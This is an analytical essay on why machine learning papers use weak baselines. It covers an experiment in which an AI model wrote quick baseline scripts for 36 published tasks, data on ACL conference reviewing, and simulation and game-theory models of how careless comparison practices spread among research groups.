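Many other scientific papers use deep learning to predict a label or a number from data, such as how well a molecule dissolves or how tightly a drug binds to a protein. Simple methods have matched or beaten deep networks here too, as they did in recommendation. Ellington and colleagues cite a study in which none of seven deep models outperformed simple baselines at predicting how altering a gene affects a cell.

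To see how often this might happen, Ellington's team took their 36 tasks from open-access papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each of its half-hour scripts, Claude Opus 5 had the training data and the test inputs, but not the test answers, internet access or pretrained models. The team made five attempts at each task and used the median of those that produced a score.

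They measured simple baseline strength, the share of the deep model's advantage over a trivial predictor that the baseline recovers:

simple baseline strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep model − trivial)

The trivial predictor might, for example, always guess the most common class. If it scores 0.50, the baseline scores 0.88 and the deep model scores 0.90, then the baseline beats the trivial predictor by 0.38 and the deep model beats it by 0.40. The baseline's strength is therefore 0.38/0.40 = 0.95. A strength of 1 means that the baseline matches the deep model.

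Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the deep model on 12 tasks, giving a strength of at least 100% on each. Six tasks with strengths below 50% pulled the mean down. All six had raw sequences or molecular structures as inputs instead of tables of measurements, though the baselines did well on several other tasks with such inputs. The script crashed without producing predictions in 23 of the 180 attempts, and counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged.

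A baseline with a strength of 95% can still be much less accurate than the deep model. In predicting the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor has an error of about 11.2 and the deep model 0.25. A baseline with an error of 0.80 would recover 95% of that gap, but its error would be more than three times the deep model's. The deep model would be far better for a chemist who needs precise energies.

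The baselines were also not always simple. The instructions asked for "a reasonable baseline model", and the limits on time and computing power were supposed to keep it simple. About 30% of the scripts that produced a score used PyTorch, a neural network library, and just over half used gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data.

The sample includes only papers whose authors had released their data, so the results may not hold for the rest of the literature. The task notes revealed the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, and the model may also have been trained on some of the papers or data.

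A smaller experiment suggests that knowing the score mattered less than the instructions in the notes. Ellington's team withheld the notes on nine tasks, four of which were also in the main study. On three of those four, the baseline did about as well as before. On the fourth, predicting finger forces from neural recordings, strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15. The notes for that task had included instructions to build a separate decoder for each person and direction of movement.

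The half-hour baselines may themselves be somewhat weak. On nine tasks, letting the model revise its script for five hours raised mean strength from 0.88 to 0.96, but with so few tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

Ellington's team did not examine the baselines in the original papers, so the 12 matched tasks and McGreivy and Hakim's 60 weak comparisons don't measure the same thing. But the matched tasks do show that in a third of the 36 papers, the deep model's published score could look impressive only when compared with something weaker than a half-hour script.

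### What cheap baselines would do to an author's incentives

In the example at the start, spending a week on a thorough baseline cut the author's chance of acceptance from 50% to 20%. An automatic baseline would save her the week, but she would still lose her lead. If she alone has the tool, she still does better by not using it. She could also run it five times and report the worst result. In Ellington's study, the best and worst attempts at the same task typically differed by 0.10 in strength.

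Her incentives change if reviewers also have the tool. They seldom have time to build baselines, especially with submissions growing so fast, but they could run a script. Checking alone is not enough, though. Suppose reviewers who discover the true half-point lead treat the paper like any other with that lead. Her chance of acceptance is then 20% if somebody checks and 50% if nobody does, so neglecting the baseline never leaves her worse off than tuning it. If reviewers instead reject every paper they catch, her chance is 50% multiplied by the probability that nobody checks. Neglecting the baseline then leaves her worse off than tuning it once reviewers check more than 60% of papers.

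McGreivy and Hakim also propose that papers not be rejected for losing a fair comparison. This would work even without checks, because authors would no longer gain more from a large lead than from a small one.

Strong baselines that are easy to run could also help show why authors leave baselines out. They remove most of the demands on time, computing power and expertise, but the reward for a large lead stays the same. If authors start to include them even where nobody checks, those demands were probably the main obstacle. If authors still leave them out, the reward is the more likely cause. So far this applies only to prediction tasks of the kind that Ellington and colleagues tested. Choosing an efficient solver for a fluid equation may need more expertise than writing a half-hour script.

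## Conference reviewing and the preference for new and complex methods

A strong baseline that anyone can run will change little if reviewers prefer new methods. Lipton and Steinhardt said that reviewers strongly favour technical novelty, but they offered no data. Conference organisers have since published reviewing rules, counts of complaints and acceptance rates, and researchers have labelled thousands of review comments. These sources show that reviewers object to papers for being simple or familiar, but they are much weaker evidence that such papers are less likely to be accepted.

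### Rules against the habit

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing, and many of their submissions pass through a shared reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. Its organisers give reviewers a list of 16 common objections that are often poor reasons to reject a paper. The table paraphrases the five that matter most for new methods and baselines.

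| Reviewer's objection | The organisers' answer |
|---|---|
| The results are not novel | Name the earlier work. Reproductions and analyses deserve a fair hearing. |
| The method is too simple | Simple solutions are preferable, because they are less brittle and easier to use. |
| The results do not beat the state of the art | A record is neither necessary nor sufficient, and its absence matters only if the authors claimed one. |
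| Nothing like this exists in the literature | More novel papers tend to be harder to publish, and reviewers may be too conservative. |
| The authors could run another experiment | This is only a suggestion, unless the paper's claim depends on the experiment. |

The list grew out of eight objections that the organisers of EMNLP, another language processing conference, published in 2020. ACL 2021's *Reviewing Advice* also covered simple methods and results that don't set a record. Organisers probably wrote such rules because they had seen the behaviour, but the rules don't show how common it is. The rules also cover reviewers who find a paper too unfamiliar, so the organisers evidently didn't think reviewers always want more novelty.

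### How often reviewers raise these objections

ACL 2023 let authors flag faults in the reviews of their papers. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) lists complaints about 12.9% of 12,606 reviews. The most common complaint, raised against 678 reviews (5.4%), was that the reviewer had relied on an objection such as "not novel", "not surprising", "too simple" or "not SOTA". The form put all of these in one category, so the count doesn't separate demands for novelty from demands for state-of-the-art results.

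The 5.4% could be too high, because authors complain most about reviews with low scores and some of their complaints were poorly justified. It could also be too low, because the count misses reviews that praise a method for being new or complicated, which authors don't complain about. According to the conference's short *ACL 2023 Peer Review Report*, only 1.2% of reviewers received three or more flags of any kind, so the problem doesn't come from a few bad reviewers.

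*LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 684 reviews written for ACL Rolling Review in 2022. GPT-4 picked out 1,776 passages from the "weaknesses" sections that might match the organisers' list. Two doctoral students labelled 500 of these by hand, using 16 kinds of shortcut as labels, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements. A different language model labelled the rest.

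The most common shortcut was to ask for extra experiments without explaining why the paper needed them, followed by complaints about insufficient novelty and about language errors. Requests for extra experiments were also the most common shortcut in the passages that the model labelled, but complaints about novelty and about failing to beat the state of the art were more common there than in the first 500 passages.

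These rankings don't show how often each objection appears in reviews generally, because GPT-4 had selected passages that resembled the list. Three people checked 100 of its selections and found that about a quarter were not shortcuts. The categories are also hard to tell apart. The two students' agreement score was 0.31 at first and 0.52 after the researchers improved the instructions and added examples, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Still, all the reviews date from after ACL Rolling Review adopted its list in 2021, so the rules had not eliminated these shortcuts.

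Some of the passages closely match what Lipton and Steinhardt described. One reviewer wrote that a paper's method amounted to adjusting a temperature setting, which researchers usually treat as another hyperparameter. The reviewer had no problem with the paper's content but doubted that this was enough for a long paper proposing a new method. Another called an approach "still useful but not very novel". Authors who read such reviews learn that a better-tuned version of a known method earns little credit, even if it works.

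A broader sample suggests that only a minority of review comments are about novelty. Na and Kim (2026), in *ReviewMap*, had three language models sort 17,654 comments on 500 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference. The models classed 80.5% as checks on whether the paper supported its claims and met the field's standards, which would include pointing out a missing baseline. Only 17.4% judged the value of the contribution, such as its novelty, importance or fit with the conference. The true share may be lower, because in a test on 470 other comments, the models put 75 in this category, while only 51 belonged there in the majority view of five people.

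Counting reviewers' comments can understate how much novelty matters, because one remark that an idea is too incremental may get a paper rejected when ten remarks about missing details would not. Na and Kim also found that judgments of value made up nearly three times as large a share of comments on strengths as of comments on weaknesses. If reviewers reward novelty mainly by praising it, authors' complaints and the weaknesses sections of reviews will show little of this preference.

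### Complexity, new methods and new questions

Reviewers may reward complexity as well as novelty. In the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that authors earn a "complexity premium" because reviewers take large models, elaborate training and intricate theory as signs of depth, and take simple baselines and small, precise experiments less seriously. He adds that this favours big laboratories, which can divide complex work among many people.

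The example of the researcher who sorts customer reviews shows how a preference for complex methods would weaken baselines. In one version, a new layer, cleaner data and a better learning rate together gained three points, almost none of it from the layer. If she reports this plainly, her finding is that cleaner data and a better learning rate improve an old network. If she presents the three changes as one system, the work looks more substantial, but nobody sees the strong baseline she could have built from the data and learning rate alone. A reviewer who wanted only novelty might discount the full system because two of its three parts are familiar, but one who wanted complexity would still prefer it.

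Diaz-Rodriguez gives no data on reviewers' decisions to show that the premium exists. He proposes judging an idea by the pattern it predicts in a model's behaviour. For example, a theory might predict that a network's early training will closely follow a simpler mathematical model, and that the match will improve as the network gets wider. The researcher then tests for this pattern and also checks a case where the theory predicts it should be absent. Such a paper doesn't need to outperform other methods, so its author gains nothing by neglecting a baseline. Diaz-Rodriguez would keep benchmarks for claims that one method works better than another, which still require a comparison.

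"Novel" can also mean a new finding instead of a new method. In *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, Yang and Zhang (2026) studied 15,328 papers and their reviews from *Nature Communications*, which publishes mainly natural science. They sorted claims of novelty into new theory, new methods and new results, and found that both authors and reviewers stressed new results. The highly cited machine learning papers examined in *Automating Ambiguity* instead mostly stressed the novelty of a method or a theoretical result.

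The difference between new results and new methods matters for baselines. When Melis and colleagues showed that a well-tuned LSTM could beat its successors, they had a new result but no new method. Researchers who wanted new results would have reason to look for such findings. However, Yang and Zhang can't show whether novelty helps a paper get accepted, because they studied only papers the journal had accepted.

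They also found that bold claims of novelty do not reliably impress reviewers. They measured how unusual each paper was by the combinations of earlier work it cited. Stronger promotional language was associated with more favourable judgments of novelty for the most unusual papers, but with more disagreement among reviewers for moderately unusual ones.

Evidence from grant reviewing seems to contradict the claim that reviewers favor novelty. In 2016, Boudreau and colleagues reported that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. This caution may not carry over to finished papers, because a proposal describes work that nobody has done yet. But the finding is consistent with ACL Rolling Review's warning that the most novel papers are harder to publish.

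Both claims can be true if they concern different kinds of novelty. A reviewer knows how to judge a new network for sorting customer reviews because it has a benchmark, a baseline and a score. A researcher who asks whether the benchmark's star ratings reflect what customers really thought has no earlier score to beat and perhaps no accepted way to test her answer. A reviewer may welcome the new network but distrust the new question and be bored by a retuned version of the older network. Such a reviewer encourages authors to keep producing new methods for existing benchmarks, and those papers most need a baseline to beat.

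### What acceptance decisions show

Reviewers' comments affect authors' incentives only if those comments affect acceptance decisions. At ACL 2023, authors had to select one or more types of contribution for each paper. Rogers and colleagues compared acceptance rates across these types, and the table shows some of the results.

| Type of contribution | Share of submissions | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
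| Reproduction of earlier work | 2.1% | 66.3% |
| Theory | 3.8% | 56.9% |
| Software and pretrained models | 12.1% | 56.8% |
| Efficiency | 9.6% | 50.3% |
| Engineering experiment, usually a new method | 61.5% | 46.7% |
| Survey | 1.6% | 44.4% |
| All papers | | 46.9% |

Reproductions had the highest acceptance rate of any type of paper, which suggests that reviewers did not insist on new methods. The percentages imply that only about 80 were submitted and 53 accepted, but the difference was still statistically significant.

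The reproductions' success has other possible explanations. Researchers who expect a hostile reception may submit a reproduction only when it is unusually good. The conference also tried to match papers with reviewers who had expressed an interest in that kind of work, so the figures may reflect sympathetic reviewers rather than typical ones. Finally, the acceptance rates combine the main conference with *Findings*, a less prestigious outlet for sound papers, so reviewers may have been willing to publish reproductions but not to give them the same prestige as other papers.

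Researchers' beliefs about what reviewers want may matter more than what reviewers actually want. If researchers think reviewers will reject a paper without a new method, they won't write one, even if reviewers would have accepted it. The very small number of reproductions fits this explanation, but it also fits researchers preferring to invent things.

Studies of other conferences have linked acceptance to many things besides novelty. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,358 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Papers with clearer writing did better. Among papers with low or borderline scores, those whose authors replied to reviewers faster and at greater length were more likely to be accepted. These are correlations, and an author with a good answer to a criticism has more reason to write a long reply. They also don't show that novelty matters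 little. Jung and colleagues didn't measure how strong each paper's baselines were.

Luck also plays a large part in which papers are accepted. At NeurIPS 2021, the organisers assigned 882 papers to two separate committees without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of them (23.0%). If both committees had accepted papers at random at the average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). About half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

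Reviewers disagree so much that a shared preference, for novelty or anything else, can only partly determine whether a paper is accepted. But an author still has an incentive to report a three-point lead over the baseline rather than a smaller one if it improves the paper's odds on average, even if the paper is often rejected anyway.

The incentive explanation depends on how a paper's novelty, its claim to state-of-the-art results and the strength of its baseline affect its chance of acceptance. None of these studies varied any of these factors and measured the effect on acceptance. The 50% and 20% chances of acceptance in the researcher's example were invented, and these studies don't provide real ones.

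The NeurIPS experiment could be adapted to measure how baseline tuning affects acceptance. Suppose researchers prepared two versions of each of 882 papers, differing only in how well they had tuned the baseline, and the organisers sent the versions to separate committees. If the tuning made no difference, the committees would still disagree on about 203 papers, but any gap between the two versions' acceptance rates would be due to chance, with a standard deviation of √203 / 882, or about 1.6 percentage points. At the usual significance threshold, an experiment of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.5 points, and would almost certainly detect a gap of 30 points, as in the invented example.

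In the real experiment, where the two copies were identical, one set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other 195, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. The main obstacle to the modified version is ethical, because authors would have to knowingly submit a misleading comparison. Organisers could avoid this by varying the description instead, for example by presenting the same experiments to one committee as a new method and to another as a careful adaptation of an old one.

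### Requests for more baselines

Reviewers do care about comparisons, since they so often request extra experiments, but it is less clear whether these requests lead authors to use stronger baselines. A reviewer can easily see that a method is missing from a table, but usually can't tell how well the authors tuned the methods they included. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to treat a badly tuned baseline as a fault but doesn't require them to run any code, and papers seldom document tuning fully, as Shehzad and Jannach found in recommendation research. Reviewers are therefore more likely to ask for another method than for better tuning of the existing ones.

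Adding a baseline to the results table can help. In the studies of feature selection, new methods won less often when authors compared them with more baselines. But if an author has a fixed amount of computing power, each additional baseline leaves less for the others. Suppose she has enough for 60 tuning runs, and one setting in ten gives a baseline a fair score.

| Baselines | Runs for each | Chance that a given baseline gets a good setting |
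|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1 − 0.9^20 = 88% |
| 6 | 10 | 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% |

Doubling the number of baselines makes a fair test of the strongest competitor less likely if it was already among the first three, but raises the chance from zero to 65% if it was missing. Asking for a particular strong method is therefore more useful than asking for additional comparisons, which supports ACL Rolling Review's advice to name the missing methods.

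Requests for the latest methods can lead authors to choose the wrong baselines. ACL Rolling Review gives "The paper is missing recent baselines" as an example of a vague criticism, but the improvement it suggests is only to name the missing recent methods. In the retrieval and recommendation studies, the baselines that outperformed new methods were often old ones, such as BM25 with RM3, SLIM and nearest neighbours. An author who compares her method with five networks from the past year may satisfy every reviewer and still omit the method most likely to beat hers.

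Neither Purkayastha and colleagues nor Na and Kim distinguished requests to add a baseline from requests to tune one, or followed papers through revision to see whether their baselines improved. Researchers could check this on open reviewing sites, which often preserve both the request and the revised paper.

### More papers for each reviewer

Checking a baseline takes time, and reviewers have more and more papers to read. In Jung and colleagues' data, ICLR submissions rose from 490 in 2017 to 8,629 in 2025. In May 2026, ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 submissions, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Its organisers say submissions are growing far faster than the supply of reviewers.

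Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that each published paper requires 15 reviews if a conference accepts one paper in five and each submission needs three reviews. At ACL 2023, a reviewer could receive up to six papers by default. Checking whether a baseline was tuned properly can take days, whereas a reviewer can write that an idea isn't novel in a minute. A heavier load therefore makes the novelty objection more tempting, although the labelled reviews don't show whether busier reviewers use it more.

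Growth has not made decisions at NeurIPS measurably less consistent, contrary to critics' fears. When the conference first had two committees review the same papers, in 2014, they disagreed on 25.9% of them. In 2021, after submissions had grown more than fivefold, the figure was 23.0%. The earlier experiment covered only 166 papers, so a modest change in either direction is possible. Consistent decisions can also be careless, because two committees without time to question a baseline will both accept the same misleading table of results.

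Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that inexperienced reviewers were more likely to demand new architectures. Students made up at least 26% of the reviewers at ACL 2023, but that figure doesn't show whether they ask for novelty more often than senior reviewers do.

### Reforms and their results

Weak comparisons may get through because reviewers lack experience or time, but giving reviewers clear instructions has had only modest results so far. ACL 2023 gave reviewers a tutorial on poor objections, but 13.4% of survey respondents said they would probably never have time for training in any format. The senior reviewers overseeing the process reported dealing with flagged faults for at least 30.6% of submissions. The true figure may be higher because the form was awkward to use.

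The treatment of short papers at ACL 2023 suggests that instructions have a limited effect on reviewers' habits. Reviewers tend to score short papers lower because they contain fewer experiments. The organisers warned reviewers about this, reworded the scoring rules for short papers and set separate acceptance targets. The main conference still accepted only 16.5% of short papers, compared with 23.5% of long ones. Some of the gap could reflect differences in quality, but reviewers' scores for short papers remained systematically lower.

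Specific feedback seems to work better than general rules. Purkayastha and colleagues had two pairs of doctoral students rewrite 50 reviews. Both pairs had ACL Rolling Review's guidelines, but only one pair also had labels marking the shortcuts in each review. Compared with the reviews rewritten without labels, judges found those rewritten with labels more constructive 70% of the time and less constructive 25% of the time. The experiment was small and measured the quality of the reviews, not whether authors responded with better baselines.

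ACL 2023 also replaced its single overall score with two, one for soundness and one for excitement. The organisers wanted to publish any sound paper at least in *Findings* and reserve the main conference for the most exciting ones. This could weaken the incentive to hide a strong baseline, because a sound paper with a small lead would still get published. Some incentive would remain, since an exciting result would earn more prestige.

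The organisers hoped that reviewers would agree more about soundness than excitement, because soundness has more objective criteria. After correcting for chance, however, agreement across all papers was about equally low for soundness (0.22) and excitement (0.23), where 1 is perfect agreement. Raw agreement among accepted papers was much higher for soundness (77%) than for excitement (37%), but reviewers rated most of these papers as sound, so they would often have agreed by chance.

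Other reforms would change what gets published. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, which are reviewed before the results are known. The size of a method's lead over the baseline then can't affect the decision, so tuning the baseline doesn't hurt the paper's chance of acceptance. Reviewers can also ask for a stronger baseline while there is still time to include it. But they could still prefer a plan for a new architecture to a plan for testing an old one, so this reform does less to remove the reward for novelty than the reward for a large lead.

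A journal that doesn't require novelty would let the researcher who tuned the older network to a record 80.3 publish that result, but an author with a new method would still want it to beat its baseline by a large margin. A workshop for negative results helps an author whose method loses to its baseline, but only if she prefers a minor publication to adjusting the comparison until her method wins.

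Conferences could also create a track for refutations, papers that show an earlier claim to be wrong. The closest example with a record is the reproducibility track at RecSys. It brought better results for old methods but did not stop researchers from introducing new recommenders with weak baselines, and exposure may still be too rare to worry them. In the invented example, where the chance of exposure was one in twenty, the embarrassment had to be as bad as losing six publications to deter an author. If a refutation track raised that chance to one in four, embarrassment as bad as losing 1.2 publications would be enough.

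## Models of how weak comparisons spread without dishonesty

Baselines can get weaker in a field even if nobody weighs a bigger lead against the risk of exposure, as the author in the earlier examples does. This happens if research groups differ in how carefully they tune baselines, the less careful groups publish more, and new groups learn from those that publish.

Suppose 10% of groups tune baselines lightly because their founders learned to work that way, and the rest tune them thoroughly. All groups submit the same number of papers. As before, a paper has a 50% chance of acceptance with a lightly tuned baseline and a 20% chance with a thoroughly tuned one. If new groups copy existing ones in proportion to their publications, the ratio of light to thorough tuners is multiplied by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 each generation.

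| Generation | Groups that tune lightly |
|---|---|
| Start | 10% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 81% |

Every group in this example works as its founder learned to, and nobody changes a habit to get ahead.

### Laboratories that inherit their methods

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated this process with 100 laboratories. They had fields such as psychology and medicine in mind, not baselines, and assumed that every researcher was honest.

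Each lab has a level of effort, *e*, from 1 to 100, which covers everything it does to avoid mistakes. It also has a power, *W*, the probability that a true hypothesis gives a positive result. Careful work takes time, so at each step a lab starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. One in ten new hypotheses is true. A false hypothesis gives a positive result with probability *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). Labs publish all positive results and no negative ones, and each publication earns a point.

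After each step, the program picks ten labs at random and removes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most points founds a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's traits, each with a 1% chance of a small random change.

These formulas show why low effort spreads. The table gives the results they imply when *W* is 0.8.

| Effort | Studies per 100 steps | False hypotheses that test positive | Papers per 100 steps | Papers that are wrong |
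|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68.0 | 88% |

When a lab cuts its effort from 75 to 15, it runs only 22% more studies but publishes two and a half times as many papers. Most of the increase comes from its higher error rate rather than the time it saves.

In the simulations, all labs started with an effort of 75. When power stayed fixed, effort fell to very low levels and false findings came to dominate the literature. When effort stayed fixed and power could change, labs ended up confirming every hypothesis they tested.

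These results tell us more about the direction of change than its speed. Each run lasted a million steps and a lab survives for about 100 steps, so a run covers about 10,000 lab lifetimes. The decline was slow because labs began identical and rarely changed. Real groups already differ widely, which would speed up selection, but even the four generations in the first example would take decades. Netflix contestants improved matrix factorization within three years, so they must have copied one another or responded to the prize directly.

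When the model is applied to baselines, the hypothesis is that a new method beats an old one, and a false positive is a lead that disappears once somebody tunes the old method properly. Effort is the work of tuning and checking the old method. New groups inherit tuning scripts, default settings and lists of competing methods. The AdamW recipe that many optimizer papers borrowed from GPT-3 spread this way.

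Selection could also explain why honest mistakes so often favour the new method. Smaldino and McElreath point out that most misunderstandings of statistics make positive results more likely, and that those that hurt careers are much less common. A group that habitually undertunes its own method publishes little and trains few successors, so its mistake dies out. In this account, researchers tune baselines by habit, and rewards determine which habits survive.

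### What replication and audits repair

Smaldino and McElreath also let labs replicate one another's studies, on terms that should have discouraged carelessness. A lab could publish every replication it ran and earned half a point for each, while the original lab lost 100 points if the replication failed. Effort fell more slowly, but it reached the minimum even when half of all studies were replications.

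In a simpler simulation without inheritance, careful labs did better on average when there was enough replication, but a few careless labs were never caught and had the highest scores of all. In the model with inheritance, new labs descend from the top scorer in a group of ten, so the lucky careless labs have the most influence on the next generation.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rewrote the original program from its published description and reproduced four of the five figures they tried. The fifth showed what happens when labs can change how often they replicate. An error in the original code had stopped those changes from having any effect, and rerunning that code would have reproduced the error. The average replication rate had drifted up to about 8% in the original. Hasty replications were certain to be published, so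 in the corrected version the rate climbed to nearly 100% before falling again. Effort fell sharply in both versions, so the original conclusion still held.

Replication probably does even less to correct errors from weak baselines than it does to correct false claims in the simulation. The simulated labs make independent errors, so a careful lab confirms a false claim only 5% of the time. But two groups that use the same badly tuned baseline make the same error, so the second will usually confirm the first group's result.

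Random audits worked better in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018), which added auditors who examine a lab's whole publication record. Without audits, only 0.2% of runs avoided a collapse in quality. Auditing 1.35% of papers raised this to 71%, and auditing 1.94% raised it to 95%.

These results depend on how labs respond. Barnett and colleagues assumed that an audited lab, its parent and its offspring would each raise their effort by five points. When nobody raised their effort, the audits had almost no effect, even though they still closed the worst labs. A rise of ten points was much less effective than a rise of five, because labs that became much more careful published less and had fewer successors. When labs started with an effort of 50 instead of 75, auditing 1.35% of papers prevented no collapses. In an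 audit of baselines, an outsider would retune the old methods in a sample of a group's papers. If a field's baselines are already weak, auditing a small share of papers may come too late.

### Assumptions behind the decline

Smaldino and McElreath expect their result to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if careless labs work faster. The first condition fits research on fluid equations, where reports of defeats are missing. The second matters less for baselines, because an author can use the time she saves to improve her own method. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) describes two of the original assumptions as pessimistic: that negative results go unpublished, and that peer review never stops a false positive. In the model, publishing more negative results and improving review reduced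 false discoveries in the literature. Labs' methods were more likely to improve when funders also chose at random among labs that met a standard of rigour.

*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) drops another assumption, that effort never helps a lab find better ideas. In one of its simulations, effort could raise the chance that a lab's hypothesis was true from 1% to as much as 25%. High effort then became stable, because a lab that cut corners tested worse ideas and got fewer positive results. Low effort also remained stable, so a field could settle at either level. When every lab got the better hypotheses regardless of effort, effort still declined.

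The corresponding question for baselines is whether tuning the old method helps an author invent a better new one. It could, since a well-tuned baseline shows which errors are left to fix. But in document retrieval, techniques that improved weak systems usually failed to improve strong ones, so a group that tunes its baselines carefully may find fewer gains to publish. If so, the original, more pessimistic result applies.

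The evidence for the decline is mixed. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences. Power to detect small effects averaged 0.24 and showed no trend between 1960 and 2011. They take this as evidence that bad methods persist because they are rewarded. But their simulation predicts that methods get worse. Unless methods were already as bad as they could get, ordinary habit explains the lack of a trend just as well. Baselines in document retrieval also showed no trend.

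They also cite the growing number of papers on young scientists' CVs. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) compared researchers who started publishing in the late 1990s with those who started in the early 2010s, in five fields that did not include computer science. The later group published 22% to 46% more papers in their first ten years, depending on the field. When Leibel divided the credit among co-authors, the change was between −9% and +8%. This weakens the claim that researchers have been producing more work by cutting corners. It doesn't rule out selection for weak baselines, because they can make each paper more likely to be accepted even if nobody writes more papers.

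### A game between authors and reviewers

Reviewers in the 2016 simulation never change their behaviour. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors and reviewers who adapt to each other. It is mainly about AI-written papers and reviews, but the mathematics applies to people too. Authors choose between work designed for acceptance and exploratory work whose reception is uncertain. Reviewers choose between assessing a paper carefully and relying on signs of quality, such as presentation, which takes less effort.

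Let *x* be the share of authors who work for acceptance and *y* the share of assessments that are cheap. An author who works for acceptance gains α + β*y* compared with one who explores. Here α is the gain when all assessment is careful, and β is how much that gain grows as cheap assessment takes over. A reviewer who chooses the cheap assessment gains γ + κ*x*. The first term, γ, sets the time saved against the satisfaction of getting the decision right, and κ measures how much extra reviewing the acceptance-oriented papers create. Whichever choice pays better spreads:

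d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(α + β*y*)

d*y*/d*t* = ρ*y*(1 − *y*)(γ + κ*x*)

The number ρ sets how fast reviewers adjust compared with authors. The model has two stable outcomes if α and γ are negative and α + β and γ + κ are positive. These conditions mean that each side prefers the better practice when everyone on the other side follows it, and the worse practice when nobody does.

The earlier example of reviewers who check baselines fits this game. A paper with a neglected baseline had a 50% chance of acceptance if nobody checked and none if somebody did, while a paper with a tuned baseline had a 20% chance either way. If *y* is the share of papers that nobody checks, neglecting the baseline changes the author's chance of acceptance by 0.5*y* − 0.2, so α = −0.2 and β = 0.5. For reviewers, suppose γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.6. Authors then prefer to neglect baselines when *y* is above 0.2/0.5 = 0.4,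 and reviewers prefer not to check when *x* is above 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

Suppose 80% of authors neglect their baselines and 80% of papers go unchecked. The table shows what happens after three reforms if authors and reviewers adjust equally fast (ρ = 1).

| State after the reform | Author's gain from neglect | Reviewer's gain from not checking | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform (*x* = 0.8, *y* = 0.8) | +0.20 | +0.18 | Neglect |
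| Some more checking (*x* = 0.8, *y* = 0.5) | +0.05 | +0.18 | Neglect |
| Much more checking (*x* = 0.8, *y* = 0.2) | −0.10 | +0.18 | Neglect |
| Both sides change (*x* = 0.4, *y* = 0.3) | −0.05 | −0.06 | Care |

The third row shows how even a large reform can fail. With 80% of papers checked, authors do better by tuning and begin to switch, but reviewers still face a heavy load and give up checking before enough authors have changed. Liu and colleagues show that a certain quantity stays constant along every path. With these numbers it is 0.3 ln[*x*(1 − *x*)] − 0.2 ln *y* − 0.3 ln(1 − *y*), and it gives the exact boundary between the two outcomes. When 80% of authors neglect their baselines, a reform aimed only at reviewers has to bring the share of unchecked papers below about 11% to succeed, although authors start to change once that share falls below 40%.

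Weak comparisons persist because no author or reviewer can fix the problem alone. An author who tunes her baseline when nobody checks only lowers her own chance of acceptance. A reviewer who starts checking spends days on it and barely changes how much checking authors expect.

Two permanent policies would end the neglect. One is for the organisers to pay for a careful assessment of a random share of papers and base those papers' outcomes on it. This works if the share exceeds 1 + α/β, which is 60% here. The other is to pay reviewers more than γ + κ, or 0.3, for careful work. A temporary policy can also have a lasting effect if it continues until the field has crossed the boundary.

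The 60% in the game is far higher than the 2% that was enough in the simulation by Barnett and colleagues, but the two kinds of audit have different effects. An author caught in the game loses one paper, while an audit in the simulation changes how a whole lab and its relatives work from then on. Light auditing is therefore more likely to succeed if it affects an author's reputation as well as the audited paper.

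### The doubtful signs

A field can settle into either general care or general neglect only if β and κ are both positive. A positive β is plausible for baselines, since checking should hurt neglectful authors more than careful ones. The sign of κ is less certain. More neglect might overload reviewers, but it also makes checking more worthwhile, because reviewers who look for weak baselines are more likely to find them. If the second effect is stronger, κ is negative. Liu and colleagues tried a version in which careful checking became more valuable as acceptance-oriented work spread, and the modeled field cycled between better and worse periods without settling.

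Their numbers are illustrative, and they assume the harm. They set the scientific value of an accepted exploratory paper at 1 and that of an acceptance-oriented one at 0.6, so the worse outcome produces 40% less value from the same number of papers. When they raised the 0.6 to 1.2, behaviour stayed the same, but the outcome that had been worse became the better one. For baselines, the harm depends on how many published gains disappear after proper tuning.

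### Measurements that would test the models

The inheritance account requires that research groups pass their tuning habits on to new groups and that weak baselines help a group produce new groups. Many machine learning groups publish their code, so researchers could check whether former students tune baselines as their supervisors did, and whether groups with weaker baselines publish more papers and place more students in research jobs.

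Comparing subfields with different rewards is another way to test for selection. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a small interview study, all three researchers in language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with state-of-the-art models, while researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. If selection is at work, groups with similar training should treat baselines increasingly differently after they enter these subfields.

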